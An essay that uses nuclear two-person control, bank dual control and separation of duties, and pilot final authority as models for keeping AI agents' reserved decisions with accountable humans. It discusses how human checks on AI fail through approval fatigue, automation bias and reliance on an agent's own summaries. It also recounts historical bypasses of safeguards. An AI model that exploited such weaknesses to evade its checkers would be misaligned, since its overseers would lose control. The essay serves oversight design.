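# Two-person rules, separation of duties and pilot-in-command authority as models for keeping decisions with humans

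## What it means to reserve a decision for a person

A reserved decision is one that a rule allows only an authorised human to make. Examples include launching a nuclear missile, releasing a large bank payment and departing from the flight rules in an emergency. Institutions have developed different ways to keep such decisions with accountable people. Nuclear forces require two people to act together, banks divide a transaction among several employees, and aviation law gives one pilot final authority. These designs matter for AI policy because AI systems now prepare and carry out actions that people used to perform, and companies and lawmakers have to choose which of those actions still require a human decision.

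### One payment, from request to release

Suppose a manufacturer's treasurer sends the bank a payment order to wire $400,000 to a new supplier. The *Payment order* section of Vermont's Uniform Commercial Code defines this as an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed or determinable amount to a beneficiary. The order may not state any condition other than the time of payment.

In *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which publishes handbooks for US bank examiners, describes what should happen next. The bank first has to establish that the order is genuine. It may use code words, call the customer back, or consult a company resolution that lists the employees who may send payments. An operator in the wire room, the department that sends and receives such orders, then keys the order into the bank's software. The message goes to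 a second terminal, where an independent employee verifies that the details are accurate and the payment is properly authorised. The bank should send it to the Federal Reserve only after this check.

The operator here is the maker, the party that prepares an action, and the employee at the second terminal is the checker, a separate party that must approve it.

The checker's decision matters a great deal because nobody can reverse the payment after its release. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, notes in *Wire Transfers* (2024) that settlement over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, is immediate, final and irrevocable. A single payment can range from one dollar to just under a billion dollars. After the release, someone has to reconcile the payment by comparing the bank's records with information from an independent source. The National Credit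 Union Administration (NCUA), in *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), gives initiator, approver and reconciler as examples of roles that a credit union with many employees should assign to different people.

### The designs and the threats behind them

The step at the second terminal is an example of two-person control, in which an action cannot go ahead unless two authorised people take part. The banking form is called dual control, and it covers both vaults with two keys and payments with two approvals. Software can enforce the rule. For example, the Federal Reserve offers banks a setting that holds all outgoing messages, or only those above a chosen value, until a supervisor reviews them.

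Two-person control protects against one person who is dishonest or mistaken. *DAFI91-101* (2020), the US Air Force's instruction on nuclear weapons safety and security, says the aim is to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to make an error or do something unauthorised. Air Force units mark no-lone zones around nuclear weapons and critical components, where nobody may be alone. The glossary entry *two-person control* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires each person to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, so a mere witness is not enough.

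*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to the protection of financial assets rather than to missile silos. Pedersen distinguishes engineered versions, such as a safe with two locks, from versions that depend on people following a procedure. Engineered versions are harder to get around, but both kinds fail if the two people conspire or if criminals threaten them at the same time.

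Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. Unlike two-person control, it covers a whole process, including steps that come long before and after the action itself. For wire transfers, the FDIC directs examiners to consider whether different people set up access rights, originate payment orders and approve them. Access rights matter because an employee who could both create user accounts and approve payments could create an account for a fictitious colleague, then use both accounts to pass the two-person check alone. Examiners also look at whether anyone who may send wires holds more than one set of credentials. After a payment has gone out, the person who reconciles the accounts makes it hard to hide.

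The threat here is concealed fraud by people with legitimate access. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes separation of duties as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A maker, a checker and a reconciler who work together can still steal the money. For two-person approvals, the catalogue suggests rotating the people who give them, so that any one pair has less opportunity to conspire.

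Now suppose the checker thinks the supplier's account number looks wrong, the treasurer insists it is right, and the payment system closes in ten minutes. Two-person control gives only a default answer, which is not to pay. A bank that wants a better answer can name one person to decide. This is a different design, called final authority, which is the legal power of one named person to decide, even against the advice of others or of a machine.

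The standard example is the pilot in command. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, makes this pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The danger is confusion over who decides, because the aircraft keeps moving even when crew members and controllers disagree or instrument readings conflict.

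### Making action harder and making it possible

Two-person control adds a person whose refusal blocks the action, so fewer actions happen, and some of the blocked ones would have been good. Final authority, by contrast, ensures that somebody can act when there is no time to gather agreement, but it requires trusting that person's judgement.

Nuclear planners know this tension as the always/never dilemma. The weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) credits the phrase to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Requiring a second key helps prevent a launch without a legitimate order, but it also adds a way for a lawful order to fail.

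Rule-writers deal with this tension by building in exceptions. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Its catalogue also includes an audited override, which lets designated people bypass an automated access control under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life, and records that they did so. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lets crews depart from its rules in an emergency to protect the weapon and the people around it, but even then no one may expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

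The choice of design depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. A wire transfer can usually wait an hour for a second approval with little harm, but a pilot with an engine on fire cannot wait for a countersignature. Anyone who wants to require human approval for an AI system's action needs to know which of these cases the action resembles, and this will differ between actions within the same system.

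### Authority, ability, veto and accountability

Proposals to keep a human "in control" often fail to distinguish four things. Authority is permission to act. Ability is the practical means to act. A veto is the power to stop an action that someone else wants. Accountability is the duty to answer for an action afterwards.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons from the ability to fire them. In most nuclear-armed states, if not all, the people with the authority rank far above those with the ability. An American president can order a launch but needs a chain of command to carry it out, and the launch crew that turns the keys has no authority to decide on war. The two-person rule divides the ability to fire the weapons between two people, which makes a launch without a proper order less likely.

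The two-person rule does much less to stop a properly authorised order that is a terrible idea. Lewis and Tertrais accept that some officers might resist an unlawful command, but they expect officers to follow the order in the vast majority of cases. This seriously limits the analogy with AI. A policy that copies the two keys has to specify whether the second person confirms that somebody with authority approved the action or judges whether the action is wise. The bank's checker mostly confirms approval. The FFIEC standard is accuracy and authorisation, so it is not the checker's job to judge whether the manufacturer should be buying from this supplier at all.

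A veto differs from a right to be heard. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that Congress could require the president, time permitting, to confer with at least the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. None of these advisers would need a veto. They might change the president's mind, but they could not block the order. A veto is also narrower than authority, since the bank's checker can stop the treasurer's payment but has no right to order a different one.

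Accountability comes after the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents, states the contrast this way: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." The reconciler in the wire room cannot veto a transfer, because the money has already gone. But the reconciler has a good chance of discovering an improper transfer, which may deter fraud and allows the bank to repair its procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot who uses emergency power to depart from the rules is similarly accountable and must send the regulator a written report on request.

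A rule that names a person as responsible, but gives them neither influence over the outcome nor enough understanding of the situation, mostly determines who gets blamed. In an experiment on a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared participants who had a meaningful choice with participants who had none. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about how people felt, so they do not show who would have prevented a crash. They do fit the usual philosophical account, on which people are responsible for an outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough.

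### Four conditions for a real decision

A person can formally hold a reserved decision and still have no influence on what happens. The decision is theirs in practice only if they are competent to judge the act, are independent of whoever proposes it, have time to judge it, and hold a power that nobody can bypass.

Nuclear rules spell out competence more fully than the other conditions. The U.S. Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety requirements, to have completed training and to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. For people who review AI systems, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring competence by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches unaided. The miss rate is the share of bad proposals that get past a checker. By the paper's test, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured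 error rate above zero is not reviewing its work.

Independence has an organisational side and an informational side. On the organisational side, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires the reviewer to be distinct from the team that builds or operates the models. On the informational side, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the human must be able to see independently what the system is doing. A checker who reports to a different manager but reads only the AI system's own summary of its work still depends on that system for every fact.

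Time is easier to measure. A designer can compare how long a competent reviewer needs with how long the process allows, and can check whether the queue is growing. The review also has to happen before the action becomes irreversible, which for a wire transfer is at release.

Bypasses often exist for ordinary reasons. Under South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a guide for business customers, the person who initiates a payment that needs dual approval cannot approve it. This rule does not apply when the payment is below a threshold or the business has no other approver. Both exceptions are understandable in a small firm, but the threshold lets an employee avoid a second approval by splitting a large payment into several small ones, unless another limit covers the total. Short staffing does not make a bypass inevitable. The NCUA notes that a credit union with few employees may rely on a board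 member to approve wire requests.

Other authors have arrived at similar lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name causal power, epistemic access (a sufficient understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Fitting intentions matter because a capable checker with plenty of time may still not want to make the effort, a problem the other lists can miss. All of these lists rest mainly on conceptual argument. Their agreement makes the conditions plausible but does not show how much protection is lost when one condition fails.

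### Why AI raises the question now

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, usually by operating other software. In the manufacturer's case, an agent could read the invoice, look up the supplier, fill in the payment order and write the explanation that the treasurer sees. The treasurer would then change from maker to checker. The wire room's procedure works partly because an operator types payment orders about as fast as a colleague can read them, but an agent can produce them faster than that.

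*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends structured human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. That amounts to a short list of reserved decisions, with monitoring and batch review for the rest. The list also has to be short for commercial reasons. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. It also warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks may not work against agents that act at superhuman speed, and that effective oversight of irreversible actions may be impossible. If so, human control in these cases depends almost entirely on approval before the agent acts.

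Approval fatigue and automation bias both weaken that approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes approval fatigue in users who confirm an agent's prompts so often that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Fatigue builds up with the number of requests, so a shorter list of reserved decisions should reduce it. A shorter list doesn't reduce automation bias, because a treasurer who already assumes that the agent is right may approve even the first request of the day without checking it properly.

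## Nuclear two-person control: the rules and the equipment

Until the late 1950s a single American airman could sometimes get access to a nuclear weapon that had no lock on it. Fred Iklé studied this danger at RAND, then a think tank for the US Air Force. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors that keep a warhead from firing unless they detect the conditions of an authorised use. In a later recollection, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé said he had recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the military install coded locks. General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and, by Iklé's account, ordered the military to implement every recommendation.

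The "two-man rule" was probably not adopted all at once. An encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates it to the late 1950s. But Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was still recommending such a rule in October 1961, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2022). Both dates can be right if the rule was applied to some weapons earlier than others.

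The Sandia report covered spontaneous equipment malfunctions, equipment failures caused by the surroundings, human accidents and deliberate unauthorised acts. A second person helps mainly with the last two. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell, and nobody on the ground could have intervened. Only a switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. A separate cockpit switch also built the two-person rule into bombers' wiring by requiring a second crew member to affirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb.

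The coded locks, which became known as permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. The National Security Archive traces the technology to worries about American weapons deployed overseas. According to the encyclopedia entry, most US nuclear weapons were fitted with the locks in 1962. Two people who conspire can defeat a two-person rule, but they still lack the code, which only a higher authority holds.

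### The Air Force's rules, clause by clause

The U.S. Air Force calls its version of two-person control the Two-Person Concept and described it in *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (AFI 91-104, 2013). "Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control taken together. The stated aim was to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component, such as a missile's guidance set.

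Each unit had to identify its no-lone zones, enforce the rule inside them and limit entry to people who qualified. A team consisted of at least two people, each of whom had to meet five requirements:

- hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons
- know the nuclear surety requirements of the task
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly
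- have completed nuclear surety training
- have a designation to perform this particular task

The ability to detect a wrong act promptly is the most demanding of these. A colleague who notices an error an hour later may help investigators, but it is too late to prevent the damage. The instruction therefore also required team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong procedure, and to report deviations to a supervisor at once.

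A specialist who did not qualify for a team could enter a no-lone zone for a specific task only if a full two-person team escorted them, and the escorts were supposed to be able to detect the specialist's mistakes. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team. The guards who controlled entry to a zone could not form a team with anyone inside it.

This design would be expensive for AI developers to copy. A company that wants two-person control over the changes an AI agent makes to its payment software needs two people who can each read a change and see what is wrong with it before it takes effect. Two managers who click "approve" on a summary would fail the Air Force's requirement, however senior they are. But the Air Force instruction set no pass mark for detecting errors, such as a maximum miss rate on planted errors, so it relied on certification and training instead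 of measured performance.

A checker has to know enough to recognise a wrong act, but the more checkers learn, the more harm they could do. William Stevens, who finished the 1961 Sandia report, feared that the military's manuals and training were thorough enough to help a bad actor understand how the weapons worked. He recommended giving the manuals to fewer people and removing unnecessary detail.

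The definition of a violation is the most transferable part of the document. A violation occurred when a lone individual in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component, even if they touched nothing. A momentary breach was not a violation if it gave nobody the opportunity to do something wrong. When more than two people maintained the rule, one could use a lavatory inside the zone without being directly observed, as long as the lavatory gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where the person was and why. Team members could also lose sight of each other briefly when constant observation was unsafe or physically impossible.

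Counting an opportunity for misuse as a violation lets an organisation learn from failures that did no harm. The equivalent rule for AI would require companies to report every period in which an agent had unsupervised access to a reserved action, whether or not it used that access. Companies that reported only harmful actions would notice far fewer of their lapses.

The instruction permitted deviations only when the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorised them or when an emergency immediately threatened the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. War plan exercises did not count as emergencies, so commanders could not relax the rule just because they were rehearsing for war. Military personnel who ignored the core provisions violated Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law.

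Seals with unique marks or serial numbers showed whether someone had opened a panel or moved a switch while nobody was watching. Only two-person teams could install them. The people who stored and accounted for the seals could not install them, so the programme also used separation of duties, although it is better known for its two-person rule.

### The rules now in force

AFI 91-104 no longer applies because the U.S. Air Force merged it into DAFI 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in 2022. DAFI 91-101 was still in force in February 2026, when *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), from Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany, directed units under the base to comply with the DAFI 91-101 chapter on the Two-Person Concept.

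The current text keeps the five requirements almost word for word. A commander must now authorise each team member, and a supervisor must verify that the person qualifies. The stated aim has changed from ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act, as in the 2013 text, to the more modest one of trying to "minimize and detect opportunities" for it. The newer wording is more realistic, since a colleague's presence makes a wrong act harder and more visible but not impossible.

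The current rules also restrict people more based on what they know. The Air Force now bars some personnel from weapon teams because of special access or an assignment code, which it explains in its instruction on studies of unauthorised launch. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022), which cover the aircraft that can launch missiles from the air, similarly bar anyone from serving on the launch crew while acting as custodian of certain code documents. This prevents one person from having both the codes and the equipment, and so being able to act without an accomplice.

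By contrast, a new Air Force exception for maintenance work relaxes the two-person requirement. When crews have removed all critical components from a launch control centre, one qualified person may monitor the door instead of two, provided that two approved combination locks secure it and no individual knows both combinations. The locks and the divided knowledge partly replace the second person.

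### From the president's order to the second vote

The Minuteman is the US Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile. Its crews sit in underground launch control centres, miles from the missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have gone at Delta One, a Cold War centre that is now part of a historic site.

Only the president could authorise a launch. An alarm would sound in the launch centre, and the two officers would hear a coded message over the speaker system. They would check that the message was authentic, then unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel. The safe held two launch keys, and each officer took one. They strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander read out the codes character by character while the deputy verified and repeated them. Then they turned their keys at the same time. The two switches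 were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

The missiles could not launch without another "vote" from outside Delta One, either from a different launch centre or an airborne command post. The officers at Delta One would have finished their part in less than five minutes, and the missiles would have reached their targets about half an hour later.

The distance between the switches is a good example of engineered two-person control. It works even when the crew is tired or careless, and no supervisor has to enforce it. The second vote adds protection against two officers in the same room who agree to do something terrible, since they would also need people elsewhere to join them. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an account from a missile wing's public affairs office, gives this as the reason for requiring several votes.

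The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) sets out the current rules, which apply even during war. Two certified officers must be on duty, and both must authenticate an execution order before either starts a command to enable a missile, which prepares it to accept a launch command, or to launch it. In normal operation, at least two launch centres must monitor each missile site in the squadron and be able to inhibit a launch there. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must begin inhibiting it immediately.

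The designers also required that a single launch command leave the other centres at least 30 minutes to recognise and inhibit it. Few approval systems for AI agents have a fixed minimum delay based on how long other people need to notice a problem.

According to Wiese, several launch centres together can override one launch centre's veto of an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the ground crews are compromised. These overrides serve the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

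### What the crew decides, and what it does not

The two officers decide only whether an order is authentic. The procedure doesn't require them to assess the evidence of an attack, the choice of targets or the alternatives to a nuclear strike.

The Personnel Reliability Program supports this division. Its managers monitor whether people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. One purpose is to find people who might launch without orders. Wiese reports that the programme also weeds out people "who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered." An officer strongly inclined to second-guess the president would be a poor fit for the job as the Air Force defines it.

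There are good reasons to ask crews only whether an order is authentic. That question has a right answer, which two junior officers with the proper materials can find within minutes. They do not have the intelligence needed to decide whether to fight a nuclear war. If each crew made its own judgement, enemies might doubt that a lawful order would be carried out, which would weaken deterrence.

Two-person control therefore does not cover the most important decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. The president has sole authority to order their use, without a countersignature. If a false warning or a persuasive AI adviser led a president to order a launch, every later check could work as designed without stopping it.

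Both officers in the crew hear the same message through the same equipment, so a fault in that equipment could mislead them both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly independent safeguards fail together. The value of a second check depends heavily on how often such failures happen. The Department of Defense has become more concerned about digital versions of this problem. In *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, it announced the first substantive change to its nuclear surety standards since 1960, made to cover digital threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) dates the reissued instruction to December 17, 2024.

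### Rivet Save: a lock takes over from a sleeping officer

In 1977 the Air Force let one of the two officers on a Minuteman crew sleep on duty. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members. They would have to return to alert duty more often, and naps would give them some relief. The naps conflicted with the two-man rule because a sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague.

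The fullest public account comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton. Blair (2015) quotes the command's declassified history for 1977, which gives the programme's nickname as Rivet Save and describes two changes to the equipment. The first was to take the code that enabled the missiles out of the launch centre, to end the centre's "independent launch capability." The second was a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code from outside, which would arrive in the same message that authorised the launch.

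Before this change, Blair argues, the lock on the missiles gave no protection. Crews kept the panel's eight-digit code switches at 00000000, and their launch checklists required them to confirm that setting before they turned the switch that enabled the missiles. In an earlier article, quoted in the forum post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*, Blair says he told this to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had insisted on the locks in the 1960s. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

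In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair disputes this, citing the Air Force's technical manuals. In the 1973 manual, the switches are set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist of that period includes no step for entering any other code. The March 1978 checklist does include such a step, which Blair says is the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

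Blair has the stronger case, because the passage from the command's own history confirms that launch centres held everything needed to enable the missiles until Rivet Save. That matters more than the dispute over zeros, where the denial might be defensible on a narrow reading, since a setting that every crew member knows is hardly a code. Blair is a fierce critic of the Air Force and selected the quotations, but gives precise references to manuals and page numbers, so others can check them.

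The Air Force relaxed the two-man rule to save money, yet protection against unauthorised launch probably improved. Blair writes that crews had already been sleeping on duty in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it. If so, the choice in 1977 was between a rule that crews routinely broke and a lock that worked even when they were asleep. A rule that requires people to stay alert through hundreds of approvals of an AI agent's actions a day could fail in the same way. It may be safer to withhold a credential the agent needs until an authorised person releases it.

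The lock replaced only part of the second officer's work. It stopped the crew from enabling missiles without a message from higher command, but an officer still had to notice tampering and judge whether a visitor belonged in the room. The U.S. Air Force used to require constant vigilance from both officers. Its current rules allow one to sleep most of the time and require both to be awake in specified situations where a second person is most useful. Both must be awake, for example, when the container holding the authentication materials is unlocked, the seals on a component are in doubt, the blast door is not secured, or anyone other than the crew is present, with a narrow exception for certain commanders.

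Rivet Save also shifted trust to the people who hold and transmit the unlock codes. A crew that receives no code can't carry out even a lawful order.

### Violations and incident counts

Officers have broken the newer rules too. In April 2013 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, and again in May at Malmstrom in Montana, crews deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept. Both officers should have been awake while the door was open, because an intruder could have walked in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, which summarises reporting by the Associated Press, says the Air Force punished the commander and deputy administratively in each case. The report found no compromise of the missiles' security. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who led the command responsible for the missiles, blamed discipline, not training.

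A much larger number comes from the Air Force's own incident reports. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 "Dull Sword" incidents between 2009 and 2013, or about 300 a year. Dull Sword is a label for a class of reportable events involving nuclear weapons. The incidents range from mechanical failures in weapons and handling equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some intentional.

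The 1,500 reports cover both broken equipment and broken rules, so they are not all failures of two-person control. There is also no count of the tasks that went well. A high total may reflect honest reporting. Spangdahlem Air Base, for example, requires its units to report even a potential Dull Sword within two days of discovering it. But the total omits violations that nobody noticed or that two colleagues agreed to keep quiet. The reports do show that deliberate violations happen even in a force with screening, repeated training and criminal penalties. A company that reviews AI actions without any of these safeguards should expect more deliberate violations.

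Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation has ever occurred, though there have been "numerous accidents" and close calls. This is reassuring, but a clean record on a very rare event is weak evidence about its probability. If the risk had been a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without a detonation would have been about one in five (0.98 to the 80th power is 0.2). We also can't tell from the record how much the second person contributed, as opposed to the locks, guards, screening and warhead design.

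Some weaknesses were found only through deliberate reviews. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member had the technical means to launch one without authorisation. Civilian officials judged the Navy's proposed fix inadequate, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars changing equipment and procedures across the fleet, according to the history published by the National Security Archive.

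## Dual control and separation of duties in banks and computer systems

In 1855, about a century before the US Air Force adopted its two-man rule, three London firms sent gold coins worth £12,000 to Paris in safes that needed two different keys. The South-Eastern Railway Company carried the safes as far as the French coast. Pedersen describes how it kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train between them could open a safe. A career criminal later confessed to defeating this arrangement. A railway insider gave him a wax impression of the London key, and he made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

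The locks worked, but the company failed to guard the keys. Bank officials in Boulogne discovered the theft when they reweighed the gold and found one firm's box about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London. The second weighing was an early form of reconciliation, but it came too late to prevent the theft.

### Deposit boxes and liability

American safe deposit companies developed two-person control further, mainly to avoid liability for losses. In 1878 Pennsylvania's supreme court found that a Pittsburgh company had not taken ordinary care of a customer's box after somebody entered the vault and opened it with a key. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association imagined a case in which a customer reported a loss and the employees all testified that only the customer had opened the box. A jury would then have to decide whether anybody else had taken the property.

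The committee complained that attendants often handled both keys themselves, sometimes with the customer out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a customer's key to a rented box and never to leave an open vault unattended. It also advised having two people present whenever an employee opened or closed the vault.

By 1914, an Illinois company had told the courts that opening one of its safe deposit boxes required "the joint act of the customer and the Company", in an inheritance tax case that it lost. Pedersen infers that two keys were standard practice by then, because the company did not present them as unusual. One legal brief is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the practice clearly existed decades before the first nuclear weapon.

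A company that adds human approvers to an AI system mainly to limit its liability has a strong reason to record each approval, but a weaker reason to make sure the approver understood what they were approving.

Requiring two keys also gives little protection against coercion. In 2004, robbers in Belfast took relatives of two Northern Bank employees hostage. Both employees had keys to the vault, and the robbers forced them to help steal £26.5 million.

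### One large payment and the people who handle it

A bank's wire room handles only the last stage of a payment, and much of the separation of duties happens earlier, inside the company making the payment. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, a professional body, describes the stages of a foreign exchange deal.

Suppose a manufacturer needs €5 million for a new machine and buys the euros from its bank with dollars. A dealer, acting as maker, agrees the exchange rate and enters the deal in the company's treasury system. Third-party software compares this entry with the bank's and sends both sides a confirmation if they match. When the dollars are due, a manager in the back office, which settles deals but does not make them, acts as checker and approves the payment. Another back-office employee releases it to an account the company fixed in advance. Someone then reconciles the bank statement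 with the company's record of the deal.

Each step blocks a different fraud. An invented deal won't match the bank's records, and a dealer who makes a real deal cannot send the money to a friend's account. Matching is probably the strongest of these checks, because the bank has its own record and its own money at stake. The association also recommends that dealers and back-office staff report to different managers. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after one trader had controlled both dealing and settlement.

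Auditors' general rule is that different people should authorise a transaction, carry it out, hold the asset and record what happened. *Security within Financial Information Systems* (de Koning, 1995) applies this rule to purchasing by having different employees prepare the order, authorise it, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The company then compares their records. If the order and the invoice are for 100 pumps but the storekeeper recorded receiving 90, the software can hold the payment even if nobody suspects a problem.

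The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2018), part of its rulebook for banks, requires banks to separate duties, use dual control, reconcile transactions and accounts regularly, and make employees take a minimum amount of leave. Leave can expose fraud because many frauds need constant work to stay hidden, and a substitute may notice them.

### How computer scientists made the rule precise

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposed eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, separation of privilege, is to require two keys instead of one wherever feasible. If different people, organisations or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. Saltzer and Schroeder gave deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples of the principle, and credited Roger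 Needham with pointing out in 1973 that it applied to computers.

Designers can use this wording as a test by asking which accident, deception or dishonest person would defeat both keys at once. A login screen that requires two passwords fails if one person knows both. Microsoft's blog post *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* makes this point and adds that smartcards are no better, since one person could insert two.

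Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An AI agent that gets permission once and reuses it for a hundred payments takes the same shortcut.

Separation of privilege applies to a single lock, but in 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney extended the idea to whole business processes. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had favoured the confidentiality that armies need over the integrity that businesses need. A bank wants to keep its ledger private, but keeping it correct is even more important.

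In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only through certified programs, called transformation procedures, which keep the records consistent. Managers assign these programs to users so that duties remain separate. The system identifies each user, enforces the assignments, logs every use and protects its own controls from tampering.

De Koning illustrates the model with a storekeeper who records deliveries in an inventory file. The company also uses that file to check on him, so he must never be able to edit it freely. He can enter a delivery only through a program that compares it with the purchase order and makes the matching entry in the accounts.

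De Koning also found two weaknesses in the model. It relies heavily on the application programs being correct, but businesses change their programs all the time, and he thought the procedures for controlling these changes were getting weaker. Somebody also has to assign the programs to users, and most systems of the time could not divide this job well, so a system manager could end up with too much power.

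Managers can separate duties in two ways. Under static separation, one clerk only prepares payment vouchers and another only issues cheques. Under dynamic separation, each clerk may do either job but may not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. Dynamic separation suits a small office because any free clerk can take the next task, but the software has to track who did what on every voucher. Dynamic separation also makes it easier for two clerks to trade favours by issuing cheques for each other's vouchers.

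Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic policy used in business that the US government's standard security mechanisms could not implement on their own, although other software could do so efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duties, even though it broke the rules of Clark and Wilson's model, the best-known formal one.

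### Splitting a secret among several people

If a lock needs two keys, losing either one locks everybody out. Relying on a single keyholder is also risky. In 2008, the only administrator with the passwords to San Francisco's city network refused to hand them over, even after his arrest.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a method that deals with both problems. It splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

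In a small example, any two of three directors should be able to recover a secret number, 5. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, like a clock with eleven hours, so 11 counts as 0 and 14 counts as 3. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 5 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. It gives each director one of the results, 8, 0 and 3.

Suppose the first and third directors meet. Their numbers, 8 and 3, are two equal steps apart. Each step must add 3, because 8 + 3 + 3 = 14, which counts as 3. Going back one step from 8 gives the secret, 5. The first director alone has only 8, which fits every secret from 0 to 10 equally well, because each secret would pair with a different random number. To require more than two directors, the computer replaces the straight line with a curve defined by more random numbers.

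If any two of the three shares are enough to recover the secret, the company can lose one share and still recover it, and a single dishonest director learns nothing. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, uses this method to protect a recovery key for the domain name system. According to Pedersen, recovering that key takes at least five people who hold shares.

The mathematics of secret sharing guarantees only that enough shares are present, not that different people hold them or that any of those people has thought about whether to use the secret.

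### Approving a change or repeating it

In most maker-checker systems, the second person only reviews the work. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built an alternative for system administrators in which the second person repeats the work (*Two-Person Control Administration*, 2009). They were concerned about people like Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union. He administered some of the FBI's counterintelligence computers, so he could look up whether he was under investigation.

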